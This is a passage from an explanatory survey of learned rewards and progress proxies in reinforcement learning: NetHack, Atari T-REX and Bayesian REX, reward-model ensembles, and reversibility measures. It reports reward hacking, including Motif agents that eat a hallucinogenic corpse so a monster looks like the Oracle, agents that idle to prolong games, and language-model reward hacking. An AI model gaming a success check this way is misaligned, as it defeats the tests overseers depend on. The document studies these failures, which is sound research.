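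The comparison included the same reinforcement learning agent without a bonus, and four versions with other bonuses. Three of these used the expert recordings. BCO learns from the agent's own play which command leads from one screen to the next, uses this to infer the experts' commands, and then trains the agent to imitate them. GAIfO rewards the agent when a classifier labels its screens as an expert's. FORM rewards it for transitions to which a model of expert play assigns a high probability. The fourth, random network distillation, does not use the recordings and rewards novelty.

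After a billion steps of training, ELE did about as well as the other methods on Score and Scout. It also succeeded on the hardest of the sparse tasks, and on four tasks the competing methods earned no reward. Its overall lead over FORM is less certain than its lead over the other methods. If one picks a task and a training run of each method at random, ELE beats FORM about 70% of the time and each of the others at least 85% of the time.

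To show how hard the Oracle task is, Bruce and colleagues recorded 170 games by an intermediate player, who found the Oracle in 48.2% of them. The successful games took the player 899 steps on average, while ELE's episodes averaged 547. One player's results give a sense of the difficulty but don't show how well the best human players could do.

Using recordings from the top 100 players instead of the top ten increased the dataset to 98,614 sessions, but the agent did worse on the Oracle task. The likely reason is that the top-ten sessions spend the largest share of their time in the early game, where all of these tasks take place. A progress estimator needs recordings of the situations its agent will meet, and much of an expert's game comes later.

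### Why inaccurate predictions still helped

Bruce and colleagues trained the network to predict how many steps apart two screens were, but only about 55% of its predictions fell within 50% of the true distance. They attribute the inaccuracy to the long distances, since players can take many different routes between two screens thousands of steps apart.

The reward uses only screens eight steps apart, which avoids the worst of the problem. When Bruce and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for its estimated distance from the start of the game, it did poorly because those estimates jumped around from one step to the next. Rewarding the change in the eight-step estimate from one step to the next worked reasonably well, but not as well as rewarding the estimate itself.

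Accuracy is also the wrong standard for this reward. A perfectly accurate network would return eight for any two screens eight steps apart, so the agent would earn as much for walking into a wall as for exploring. The reward is useful only because the network has no direct measure of elapsed time and must estimate it from what has changed between the screens.

Suppose two screens are eight steps apart. If the character has only taken a few steps across a familiar room, either screen could have come first, so the estimate of the steps between them with the smallest average error is close to zero. If a new corridor has appeared on the map, or the character has gained an experience level, the order is clear. Such changes usually take a while, so the estimate is positive and may be well above eight. The agent therefore earns more for these changes than for crossing the room.

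Random errors matter less because the agent learns from many steps. Bruce and colleagues show this on an empty 200-by-200 grid, where their demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and toward the goal otherwise. A single walk reveals little about where the goal is, but over many walks the random moves cancel out and the slight drift toward the goal remains. The progress model built from these walks pointed toward the goal, and an agent that followed it took much straighter paths than the demonstrator. Without the model, the same agent was still far from the shortest path after 20,000 episodes.

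Consistent errors would not cancel in this way. If the network always scored some pointless activity as progress, more training would only make the agent better at that activity.

### The timer experiment

Bruce and colleagues found one such error and removed it before their main experiments. Recent versions of the NetHack learning environment show the game's turn count on the screen, so the team replaced the count with zeros for every method they tested. They also trained progress models that could read the count, to see what difference it made.

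The network's prediction error was much lower when the turn count was visible, as expected, because subtracting one count from the other nearly gives the answer. To find out what the network was using, Bruce and colleagues measured how strongly its output responded to small changes in each part of the screen. When the count was visible, the output responded disproportionately to it and hardly at all to the rest of the screen. When they hid the count, the response shifted to the dungeon map and the character's statistics.

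On the Depth 4 and Oracle tasks, agents rewarded by the network that read the turn count explored badly and scored much lower than agents rewarded by the other network. Almost anything an agent does in NetHack advances the turn count, including random key presses, so the network rewarded nearly everything it did.

Learnfun was similarly prone to treating frame counters in console memory as signs of progress. The NetHack experiment adds a direct comparison between two networks. The one that relied on the clock had the lower prediction error on held-out recordings but supplied the worse reward, so choosing between them by that error would have selected the wrong network.

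Removing the turn count was easy because it has its own place on the screen. Bruce and colleagues warn that in other settings time may show in subtler ways that are harder to remove. They also describe tasks for which a clock might help, such as balancing a pole. The goal there is to keep the pole upright, so success looks much the same after a minute as after a second, and a network without a clock would measure no progress to reward.

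Without the clock as an input, the network responded to dungeon level, experience level, gold and armor, all of which matter to a player. It also responded to the game's score, another questionable input, so the learned reward may have some of the score's faults.

### Faster than the experts

Bruce and colleagues added up the estimated progress over the first 500 steps of a hundred games from each source. The agents accumulated it much faster than the experts, and faster than the intermediate player who was trying to reach the Oracle. Bruce and colleagues describe the agents' play as "relatively reckless" and people's play as more careful.

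The reward may explain this. An expert who waits to recover health or retreats from a dangerous monster spends many steps on screens that change little. Those steps may be why the expert is still alive a thousand steps later, but a comparison over eight steps can't show that. The network therefore scores caution low and scores a dash for the stairs as very fast progress. The recordings come from people who survived long enough to become experts, and they contain few examples of what happens to a weak character who only hurries.

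Recklessness may even have been sensible for the tasks in the paper. The Depth 4 task ends as soon as the agent reaches that level, so the character doesn't need to be in a condition to survive much longer. Longer-term survival would be very important to anyone using the same reward to win the game, which is what the recorded players were trying to do.

### Measuring progress by who went on to win

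Paglieri and colleagues also used records of human play, but to grade agents rather than train them. Their benchmark, BALROG, tests language models as agents in a set of games, of which NetHack is the hardest. Because NetHack's in-game score measures progress poorly, they built a new measure from a large collection of human games.

For each game, they noted the dungeon levels and experience levels the player reached and whether the player won. From these they calculated the chance that a human who had reached a given dungeon level went on to win, and did the same for each experience level. An agent's *progression* is the value for its deepest dungeon level or for its highest experience level, whichever is larger. A character that stays at the first dungeon level and the first experience level gets 0%, and a win counts as 100%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks,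 dungeon levels range from 1 to 50 and experience levels from 1 to 30.

Taking the larger value can flatter an agent that dives without growing strong. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Agent | Deepest dungeon level | Humans who won from there | Highest experience level | Humans who won from there | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver | 10 | 12% | 3 | 1% | 12% |
| Fighter | 4 | 3% | 8 | 9% | 9% |

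The diver runs for the stairs on every level and dies soon after reaching dungeon level 10. It still gets the higher grade, because 12% of the people who reached that level went on to win. But most of those people had strengthened their characters first. Suppose 1,000 human games reached level 10 and 120 of them were won, but the player arrived with an experience level of 3 or less in only 40 of the 1,000. If one of those 40 games was won, the diver's chance of winning, judged by similar human games, is 2.5%, about a fifth of its grade. Depth predicts winning among people partly because people tend to get strong before they go deep, but an agent can go deep without getting strong.

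Using the smaller of the two values would catch the diver but underrate experts who keep their experience level low on purpose. A table of win rates for each combination of depth and experience would handle both cases, though some combinations might be too rare among human players for a reliable estimate.

BALROG uses progression only as a grade, so agents don't normally train to exploit it. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that progression changes too seldom to be a good training reward, and proposes rewarding newly seen squares instead, as in the Scout task. A large enough bonus for winning would then make it worthwhile to finish the game, because a dungeon has a finite number of squares, whereas the score is unlimited.

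### What recent agents score

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on NetHack. The models averaged a progression of 0.69% with the game's basic commands and 1.98% with a library of coded skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The best result, 5.25%, came from a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, that first learned to imitate a larger model's use of the skills and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

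Their results offer some evidence that depth and progression don't always move together. After reinforcement learning with basic commands, Qwen-3.5-4B had a progression of 1.94%, and its deepest dungeon level averaged 1.54. The untrained model with the coded skills went deeper, averaging 2.45, but had a lower progression of 1.49%. Much of the trained model's progression must have come from experience levels.

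The two parts of the measure diverged in practice, but the agent that went deeper scored lower. This doesn't show that progression overstated either agent's strength. A direct test would have people and agents with equal progression continue from the same positions and compare how long they survived. Neither Cupiał and colleagues nor Paglieri and colleagues ran this test.

The reward in these training runs was the change in the game's score. Qwen-3.5-4B's average score with basic commands rose from 36 to 335, and its progression from 0.29% to 1.94%. So the score is a usable training signal for a beginner, who needs to kill a few monsters and find some stairs. Its faults matter more later, when an agent is strong enough to keep scoring from easy kills.

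*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that a language model has since won the game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. A win would score 100% in BALROG, but this wasn't a BALROG run, and Astra had written its own software for reading the screen, entering commands and keeping notes. Low scores on the benchmark therefore reflect the setup a model plays through as well as the model itself.

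Ryan and colleagues at the software testing company Antithesis say AI wins so far have depended on lucky dungeons and characters that suit beginners. They report that their own product, which searches for a winning sequence of moves, finds one within five minutes for nearly 80% of starting conditions.

### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

NetHack players have also written a great deal about the game, and language models have learned from it. Klissarov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a reward without recordings of experts. Their method, Motif, relies on the short messages that NetHack prints on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." It works as follows:

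1. They collected screens from agents at many stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs from them.
2. They showed the two messages in each pair to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was better. It could also choose neither. The instructions favored killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs.
3. They trained a network to give each message a number r, such that the probability of preferring message a to message b was e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).
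4. They set low values of r to zero and divided the rest by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode.
5. They trained agents on the result, either alone or together with a task reward.

The division in step 4 guards against the kind of loop the corridor agent got stuck in under a gains-only reward, because an agent that keeps opening and closing the same door earns less reward each time.

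Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. One reason may be that the language model's preferences give agents reward for useful events before those events raise the score. Opening a door, for example, scores no points in NetHack but often leads to something that does. Agents trained on both rewards scored higher still, although they took more risks and died sooner than those trained on Motif's reward alone.

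With both rewards, the agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes on the Oracle task, where every earlier method without human demonstrations had failed. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never left the first dungeon level, and the Oracle is several levels below it.

The agents had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. The agents then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if it attacked them. If they lived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The environment then marked the task complete, because it checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle.

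This is reward hacking, but the flaw is in the hand-written test for success, not in the reward that Klissarov and colleagues derived from the messages. That reward taught the agents to stay alive and fight, which they had to learn before they could exploit the flaw. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produce unwanted behavior together even though each leads to acceptable behavior separately.

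The name makes the task reward sound a little better than it was. Agents trained on that reward alone learned nothing useful, so their training didn't show whether its test for success could be exploited. A stronger agent might have discovered the hallucination without Motif.

The behavior disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model, even though the meaning stayed nearly the same. With the new wording, the agents went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task. The researchers also tried a version of the Oracle task in which success didn't count while the agent was hallucinating. Motif still performed well, but with a lower success rate.

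## Atari games: rewards learned from ranked recordings

The NetHack progress estimator needed recordings of the game's best players, but many tasks have only recordings of mediocre attempts, some better than others. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used these differences to learn rewards for games on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), takes recordings ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that is higher for the better ones. An agent trained to maximize this reward may outplay everyone in the recordings.

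### From a ranking to a reward

For each game, Brown and colleagues saved an agent at intervals during its training and recorded 12 of the saved versions playing once each. They ranked the recordings by score but hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. T-REX doesn't use the players' button presses.

The network assigns a reward to each frame, and the sum over a recording is its predicted return, R. T-REX then compares two recordings with the formula that Motif used for two messages. If recording j ranks above recording i, the network's probability of getting the order right is

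P = e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)),

and the loss is −log P, added up over the pairs. With predicted returns of 2 for the worse recording and 3 for the better one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the returns the other way round, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the better recording's return above the worse one's.

Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs. For most games, Brown and colleagues therefore cut out 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 frames long, and labeled them by the rank of the recordings they came from. The two snippets in a pair have the same length, and the one from the higher-ranked recording never starts earlier than the other. Brown and colleagues think this rule helped because it encourages rewards that rise as the game advances. The rule also creates a shortcut like NetHack's turn count, since any on-screen sign of elapsed time helps predict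 the label.

### Rankings that nobody made

A learning agent usually improves, so the order in which it made its recordings could replace a ranking by score. Brown and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots that had to run forward, not on Atari games. Using only the recording order, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight combinations of robot and recording quality. In one case, a two-legged "half-cheetah" covered a distance of 51.4, compared with 12.5 in the best recording. T-REX did not beat the best recording for a four-legged "ant" with fairly good recordings, even when it had the true ranking.

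This variant uses the time since the agent began training as its progress proxy, not the time since the game began. It assumes that the agent plays better as training goes on, which would be false if the agent got worse or picked up a bad habit.

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) instead produced rankings by training a network to copy a player, making it act at random more and more often, and ranking the noisier play lower. This method, D-REX, beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that in more complex settings, extra noise may not make play steadily worse.

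### How well the agents played

Using recordings ranked by score, T-REX trained agents that beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the agent scored 221 and the best recording 32. In Hero, a maze game, the agent scored nothing, while the best recording had 13,235 points. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the recordings were weak, so beating them was a modest standard.

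The results were less consistent when the data came from people. T-REX beat the best of 12 novice recordings in three of five games. When paid online workers ranked the original recordings, T-REX beat the best one in five of eight games, although the workers labeled only 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game.

An agent can score highly even when its learned reward tracks the true score poorly. This happened in Q\*bert, where the agent scored 32,346 points, against 800 in the best recording. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed.

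### Why long games look good

Like the corridor's level reward, a reward for each frame can favor staying in the game over playing it well. Suppose an idle player earns 0.2 per frame for 1,000 frames, while a skilled player earns 1.0 per frame but loses after 150 frames. The idle player ends with the higher total, 200 to 150.

Training on snippets of equal length can't correct this. Adding the same constant to every frame's reward changes both sums in a pair by the same amount, so P stays the same. If we subtract 0.5 from each frame's reward in the example, the idle player gets −300 and the skilled player gets 75. Both versions of the reward fit the snippets equally well, but they give the higher total to different players. Comparing the snippets can show which frames are better than others, but not whether an extra frame should raise or lower the total.

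In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used a function to squeeze the network's output between 0 and 1 before giving it to the agent as reward, so every extra frame added some reward. This encourages the agent to prolong episodes, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls "survival bias". Rewards that are always negative encourage the agent to end episodes early, and *DERAIL* (2020) includes small test environments for both problems.

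Discounting weakens the incentive to idle. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.99, the idle player's total reward falls to about 20 and the skilled player's to 78. But if idling can go on forever, it still earns about 20, so skilled play has to last more than 22 frames to earn more.

The easiest way to prolong an Atari game is often to avoid starting play. In Breakout, the ball doesn't move until the player releases it, so an agent that never releases it can't lose, much as in the paused Tetris game. An agent can also prolong a game by playing on while avoiding a decisive result. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games that neither side clearly won.

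These methods usually learned more than survival. Brown, Goo and Niekum compared D-REX with an agent that received 1 point for every step it stayed alive. D-REX scored higher in every Atari game they tested except Pong.

### Keeping many rewards

Many different rewards can reproduce the same ranking, but T-REX trains an agent on just one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed a version that keeps a large sample of them. Bayesian REX works as follows:

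1. Train a network to summarize what is on the screen in 64 numbers, called features. Its training tasks include reproducing the ranking and predicting temporal distance. Then freeze the network.
2. Define the reward as a weighted sum of the features. The predicted return of a game is then the same weighted sum of the features' totals.
3. Start with random weights and change them slightly, 200,000 times. Accept or reject each change at random, with better odds for weights that fit the ranking better.
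4. To evaluate a policy, play 100 games with it and calculate its predicted return under each set of weights in the sample.

The result is a range of predicted returns, one for each sampled reward. Brown and colleagues report the mean and a pessimistic estimate, the 5th percentile, which 95% of the predicted returns meet or exceed. A laptop can produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes because changing the weights doesn't require training a new agent.

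To check for survival bias, the researchers wrote a policy that does nothing. No agent learned this policy, so the test shows what the reward would favor but doesn't show which policy training would produce. They compared the do-nothing policy with agents partly trained on the true score. The table lists the best of these agents for three games, along with a Breakout agent trained on a reward from Bayesian REX.

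| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | Pessimistic estimate | True score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best comparison agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | Best comparison agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Breakout | Trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 8,780 |
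| Seaquest | Best comparison agent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

In **Beam Rider**, a spaceship shoots at enemies. An agent that does nothing scores almost twice as high by the mean as the best comparison agent. The comparison agent earns about 19 times as much per step, but the idle agent's game lasts 34 times as long, ending only when the emulator cuts it off.

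The pessimistic estimate exposes the problem. The recordings show agents trying to play, so they provide little evidence about the value of a long idle stretch. Reward functions that score the recordings similarly can therefore score idle frames differently. The mean estimate is a gain of 0.001 per idle step, while the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 0.016. Over 99,994 steps, these add up to 102.5 and −1,557.1.

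**Breakout.** The pessimistic estimate gives a weaker warning against doing nothing here, and it wrongly flags an excellent agent. The estimate for doing nothing is 1.0, which is below the best comparison agent's but above the weakest one's 0.5, even though that agent scored 1.9 points. The lowest estimate, −370.2, belongs to the agent that scored 401. Brown and colleagues suggest that its play was too unlike the recordings, the best of which had scored 32 and never reached the top rows of bricks. The spread of predictions measures how unfamiliar a policy is, so it can be as wide for excellent play as for cheating.

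**Seaquest.** The player steers a submarine, and the pessimistic estimate does not flag the idle policy as bad. Under at least 95% of the sampled rewards, the predicted return for doing nothing is 842.5 or more, while the mean for the best comparison agent is 55.8. This is probably because the average reward is close to a fixed reward for each step survived. Mean return divided by number of steps is about 0.025 for both the idle policy and the best comparison agent. Bayesian REX compares whole recordings, and better players usually last longer, so rewarding survival fits the ranking well.

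Adding recordings of the disputed behavior solved both problems. In Seaquest, one 3,000-step clip of doing nothing, ranked last, lowered the idle policy's mean to −321.7. In Breakout, the researchers ranked one idle game below the original recordings and one game by the high-scoring agent above them. The high-scoring agent's pessimistic estimate rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

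Two other results support the explanation based on length. In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing doesn't prolong the game, and it ranked below all the comparison agents even by the mean. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing but got higher estimates than shooting only some columns of aliens, which scored 315. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three styles with the highest true scores also had the three highest predictions.

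### When all the rewards share an error

Equal length doesn't remove every error. In Beam Rider, an agent trained on an early version of Bayesian REX learned to tap left and right, which kept its ship between two lanes of enemy fire. It scored 2.2 points over 2,000 steps, and the finished method correctly ranked it last. But the finished method also ranked an agent trained on the method's own reward, which scored 649, above one trained on the true score, which scored 2,135. The pessimistic estimates also ranked these two agents in the wrong order.

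*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes how this can happen. If a learned reward depends on features that accompany success but don't cause it, optimizing that reward drives the agent away from the situations in the training data, and predicted reward is high while true reward is low. Sampling more reward functions helps only if some of them don't depend on those features.

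Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the limits of using disagreement among evaluators as a warning. In a simple version of their model, each evaluator's error is c + u, where c is shared by all evaluators and u is specific to each. With J evaluators, the error of their average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while their expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J. With ten evaluators and Var(u) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.9 whether Var(c) is 0 or 4, but the variance of the average's error is 0.1 when Var(c) is 0 and 4.1 when it is 4.

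They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every evaluator overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were really that much better. Telling these cases apart takes outside information or further assumptions. In Seaquest, the ranked clip of a player doing nothing provided such information.

Most later experiments involve language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between two answers, using the same kind of loss as T-REX. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and size. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on answers optimized for one of them. Averaging the scores of five models reduced reward hacking, especially if the models differed from the earliest stage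 of training. But the researchers found five hacks that all the models in a group rewarded. In one, about half of the optimized answers were lists, compared with 8% in the training data. They suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the data.

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely confirms this picture:

- **Disagreement is real.** *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data scored identical answers differently.
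- **Averaging helps, but not indefinitely.** *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem on why averaging reduces reward hacking. In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), however, the combined reward from several evaluators kept rising late in training while accuracy on math problems fell.
- **No method of estimating uncertainty is reliably best.** *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four. The closest to Bayesian REX, which estimates a distribution over the weights of the last layer, did best in most settings but not all. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning, where agents would push against the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise finds that existing methods help to pick out reliable predictions, but inconsistently across datasets.

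*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes unfamiliarity directly instead of relying on disagreement between models. It lowers the reward for answers whose features lie far from those of ordinary answers. This penalty can catch an error that the models share if the error occurs on unfamiliar inputs. But it would probably also penalize the Breakout agent that scored 401, because none of its training recordings showed play that good.

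## State variables that rise with time

Learnfun, Explore Like Experts and T-REX all learned from recordings of somebody playing a game. A program can also look for whatever rises with time when the agent has no task, as *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) did with agents that act at random.

One method learns a function h that gives every state a number, with higher numbers for states that tend to come later. If a robot moves clumsily around a room full of vases, the number of broken vases rises and never falls. A function trained only to increase with time can therefore learn to count broken vases without being given any information about what a vase is or whether people object to breaking them.

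### Deriving h for one vase

The method chooses h to make its average rise from one step to the next as large as possible, minus a penalty on the size of h. Without the penalty, the program could increase the average forever by multiplying h by larger and larger numbers. In the simplest version, for runs of N steps, it maximizes

(1/N) Σₜ E[h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] − (λ/2N) Σₛ h(s)²,

where E is the average over many runs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rises within a run cancel in the same way as the corridor's difference rewards, leaving the last value of h minus the first. The first term therefore depends only on p₀(s) and p_N(s), the probabilities that a run starts and ends in state s. Setting the derivative with respect to each h(s) to zero gives

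h(s) = (p_N(s) − p₀(s)) / λ.

So a state has a high value if runs end there more often than they start there.

Suppose every run starts with an intact vase, the agent breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step, and nobody mends it. After ten steps, the vase is still intact in 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of runs. With λ = 1, h is 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 for the intact vase and 0.65 for the broken one, so h rises by 1.30 when the vase breaks.

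Now suppose the agent can stand on the left or right side of the room and crosses over with probability 0.1 at each step, in either direction. The result depends on where it starts:

| Change | Runs in the earlier state at the start | After ten steps | Rise in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase goes from intact to broken | 100% | 35% | 1.30 |
| Agent goes from left to right, having started on a random side | 50% | 50% | 0 |
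| Agent goes from left to right, having always started on the left | 100% | 55% | 0.89 |

If each run starts on a random side, h is flat, as it should be for a move that the agent can reverse. But if every run starts on the left, h rises when the agent crosses the room, though less than when the vase breaks. Longer runs don't fix this, because as N grows, the rise approaches 2 for the vase and 1 for the harmless move. Rahaman and colleagues prove that h is zero everywhere if the system starts at equilibrium, meaning that the probabilities of its states don't change over time. Real recordings can easily violate this condition because they often start from the same place every time.

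The formula also uses only the start and the end of each trajectory. If four states always follow one another in the same order, their values are proportional to −1, 0, 0 and 1, so h doesn't rise between the second and third states. Rahaman and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing the squared change in h between steps. This gives values proportional to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which rise equally at each step.

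### What h picked up in experiments

For problems with too many states to list, the researchers trained a neural network to calculate h. One test used a seven-by-seven grid with vases on about half of the squares. A vase broke whenever the agent stepped on its square. The network learned from 4,096 random runs of 128 steps each. In a new run, h rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke and stayed level otherwise, so it in effect tracked the number of broken vases.

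The researchers then added distractions to the state. A patch of random pixels made h noisier, but the jumps were still easy to see. A patch whose pixels increased steadily with time worked as a clock and made h rise at every step, whatever the agent did. Most of the jumps were still visible above this rise. The clock did less harm here than the turn count in NetHack, where the network hardly responded to anything else.

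In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box against a wall is hard or impossible to move away from it. The network learned this from random play, and h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. The value of h can fall again if the agent moves the box away, because the method makes h rise on average, not in every run.

In two other tests, h rose as the state moved away from the task's goal. In Mountain-Car, the goal is to get a car with a weak engine out of a valley. The researchers added friction, so a car driven at random tended to settle at the bottom, and h was highest for a car at rest there. Without friction, h was nearly constant. In a garden of 49 tomato plants, each plant lost 2% of its maximum moisture per step unless the agent watered it, and a plant that dried out completely died. h rose as the plants dried, and it fell when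 the agent watered one.

### The same function as reward or penalty

Rahaman and colleagues propose three uses for h, all based on the difference

η(s → s′) = h(s′) − h(s).

η measures *reachability*. A positive value suggests that s′ is easier to reach from s than s is from s′. Values add up along a route, so breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. Two states with no route between them can have the same h, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the agent can move freely between them.

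To discourage side effects, the designer can subtract β · max(η, 0) from the task reward, where β sets the size of the penalty. This is a gains-only reward with its sign reversed, so the agent loses reward for breaking a vase and gets none back for mending it. In the vase grid, the researchers gave an agent 1 point for each step toward a goal and subtracted 4 for each step with a large rise in h. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty but also reached the goal less often. The researchers didn't ensure that there was a route around the vases, so some layouts may not have had one.

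The third use is an exploration bonus of −η, which rewards the agent for reaching states that random behavior rarely reaches. In Mountain-Car, this means getting out of the valley. In the tomato garden, the researchers subtracted a running average of η to remove the effect of steady drying, and the resulting reward closely tracked how much moisture the agent restored. They expect the bonus to work less well for tasks that require irreversible steps.

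Both the penalty and the bonus discourage the agent from raising h, while the progress proxies in earlier sections reward it for raising something similar. Neither sign is right in general. Rahaman and colleagues mention the disappearing bricks in Breakout as an example of irreversible change. If a random player knocks out a brick with probability 0.1 per step, the calculation is the same as for the vase, and so is h. But knocking out bricks is the whole point of Breakout. More recordings of random play wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in what people want:

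| Setting | What raises h under random behavior | What people want |
|---|---|---|
| Room with vases | Breaking vases | Intact vases |
| Breakout | Knocking out bricks | Knocking out bricks |
| Tomato garden | Plants drying out | Watered plants |
| Mountain-Car with friction | Car settling in the valley | Car out of the valley |
| Any state with a clock | Waiting | Usually nothing to do with the clock |

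A reward for raising h would lead the robot to break the vases, and a penalty would teach the Breakout player to avoid breaking bricks. Achievements can also be reversible. A clean plate can get dirty again, and a Sokoban player can push a box off its goal square if there is room to get behind it.

### Guessing which observation came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility without giving each state a value. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network is confident, the agent has probably done something between the two observations that it can't undo, but if the network does no better than chance, the agent probably moves back and forth between them.

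For example, in a run of four frames, the agent is on the left, right, right and left, while the vase is intact, intact, broken and broken. The "left" frame comes first in two of the four possible pairs of a "left" and a "right" frame, while the "intact" frame comes first in all four pairs of an "intact" and a "broken" frame.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate either to penalize actions that look irreversible or to block them. In simple test tasks, these methods produced policies that never failed and caused no side effects, even without a task reward. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent can't raise the pole once it falls, so avoiding irreversible actions requires keeping it upright. The researchers acknowledge that some irreversible actions are desirable, in which case the penalty could become a reward.

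A consistent order doesn't prove that a change is irreversible. In the recordings of a person walking down the corridor, cell three always comes before cell four, so the network would predict that order with high confidence even though anyone can walk back. If the agent that produced the data seldom goes back, the network can mistake a reversible move for an irreversible one, which *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists among the method's weaknesses.

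They instead estimated how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps after taking a given action, and penalized low estimates. They also added a *rollback*, which puts the agent back in its previous state when a move looks much worse than expected. They tested the penalty and the rollback on two small grid tasks, with 100,000 episodes for each version of the agent. In Cliff Walking, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff, which sends it back to the start. In Taxi, it picks up and delivers a passenger.

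| Agent | Cliff Walking: average return | Falls per episode | Taxi: average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 |
| With reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 |
| With rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 |

The rollback produced all the improvement, and the penalty alone made the agent slightly worse than an ordinary learner. Sorstkins and colleagues blame moves that leave the agent where it was and falls that reset its position. For example, a fall from the starting square puts the agent back on that square, so the estimate can rate one of the worst moves in the task as easy to reverse. The penalty probably also discouraged useful moves, because an agent that walks steadily toward the goal doesn't return to the squares behind it.

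A robot that has pushed a cup off a table can't restore the previous state by rollback. For *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks with traps of adjustable extent. The method from *Learning to Undo* was among those that got stuck more often as the traps grew. They also point out that an object lying still on the floor looks the same forward and backward in time, so a network that judges temporal order can't tell whether the object is permanently out of reach. This objection applies when an agent checks whether it is already stuck. The fall itself has a clear direction in time, so the network could still warn against the push that causes it.

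Shaik and Venkataraman get their labels by saving the simulator's state and searching for a way back to it. By this test, 28.3% of the 44.9 million transitions in their dataset were irreversible failures. A failed search doesn't prove there is no way back, but it is better evidence than the order of events in a recording.

Other recent methods also avoid relying on temporal order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies the actions of language-model agents by their effects on the outside world, and calls an action irreversible if there is no practical way to compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) calculates a graded reversibility score from typed relations and works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action. These methods don't depend on how often an earlier agent returned to a previous state, but they need a description of what each action does. They also don't assess whether an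 action is a good idea. For example, sending an email is hard to undo, but it may be exactly what the user asked for.

### Who made the recordings

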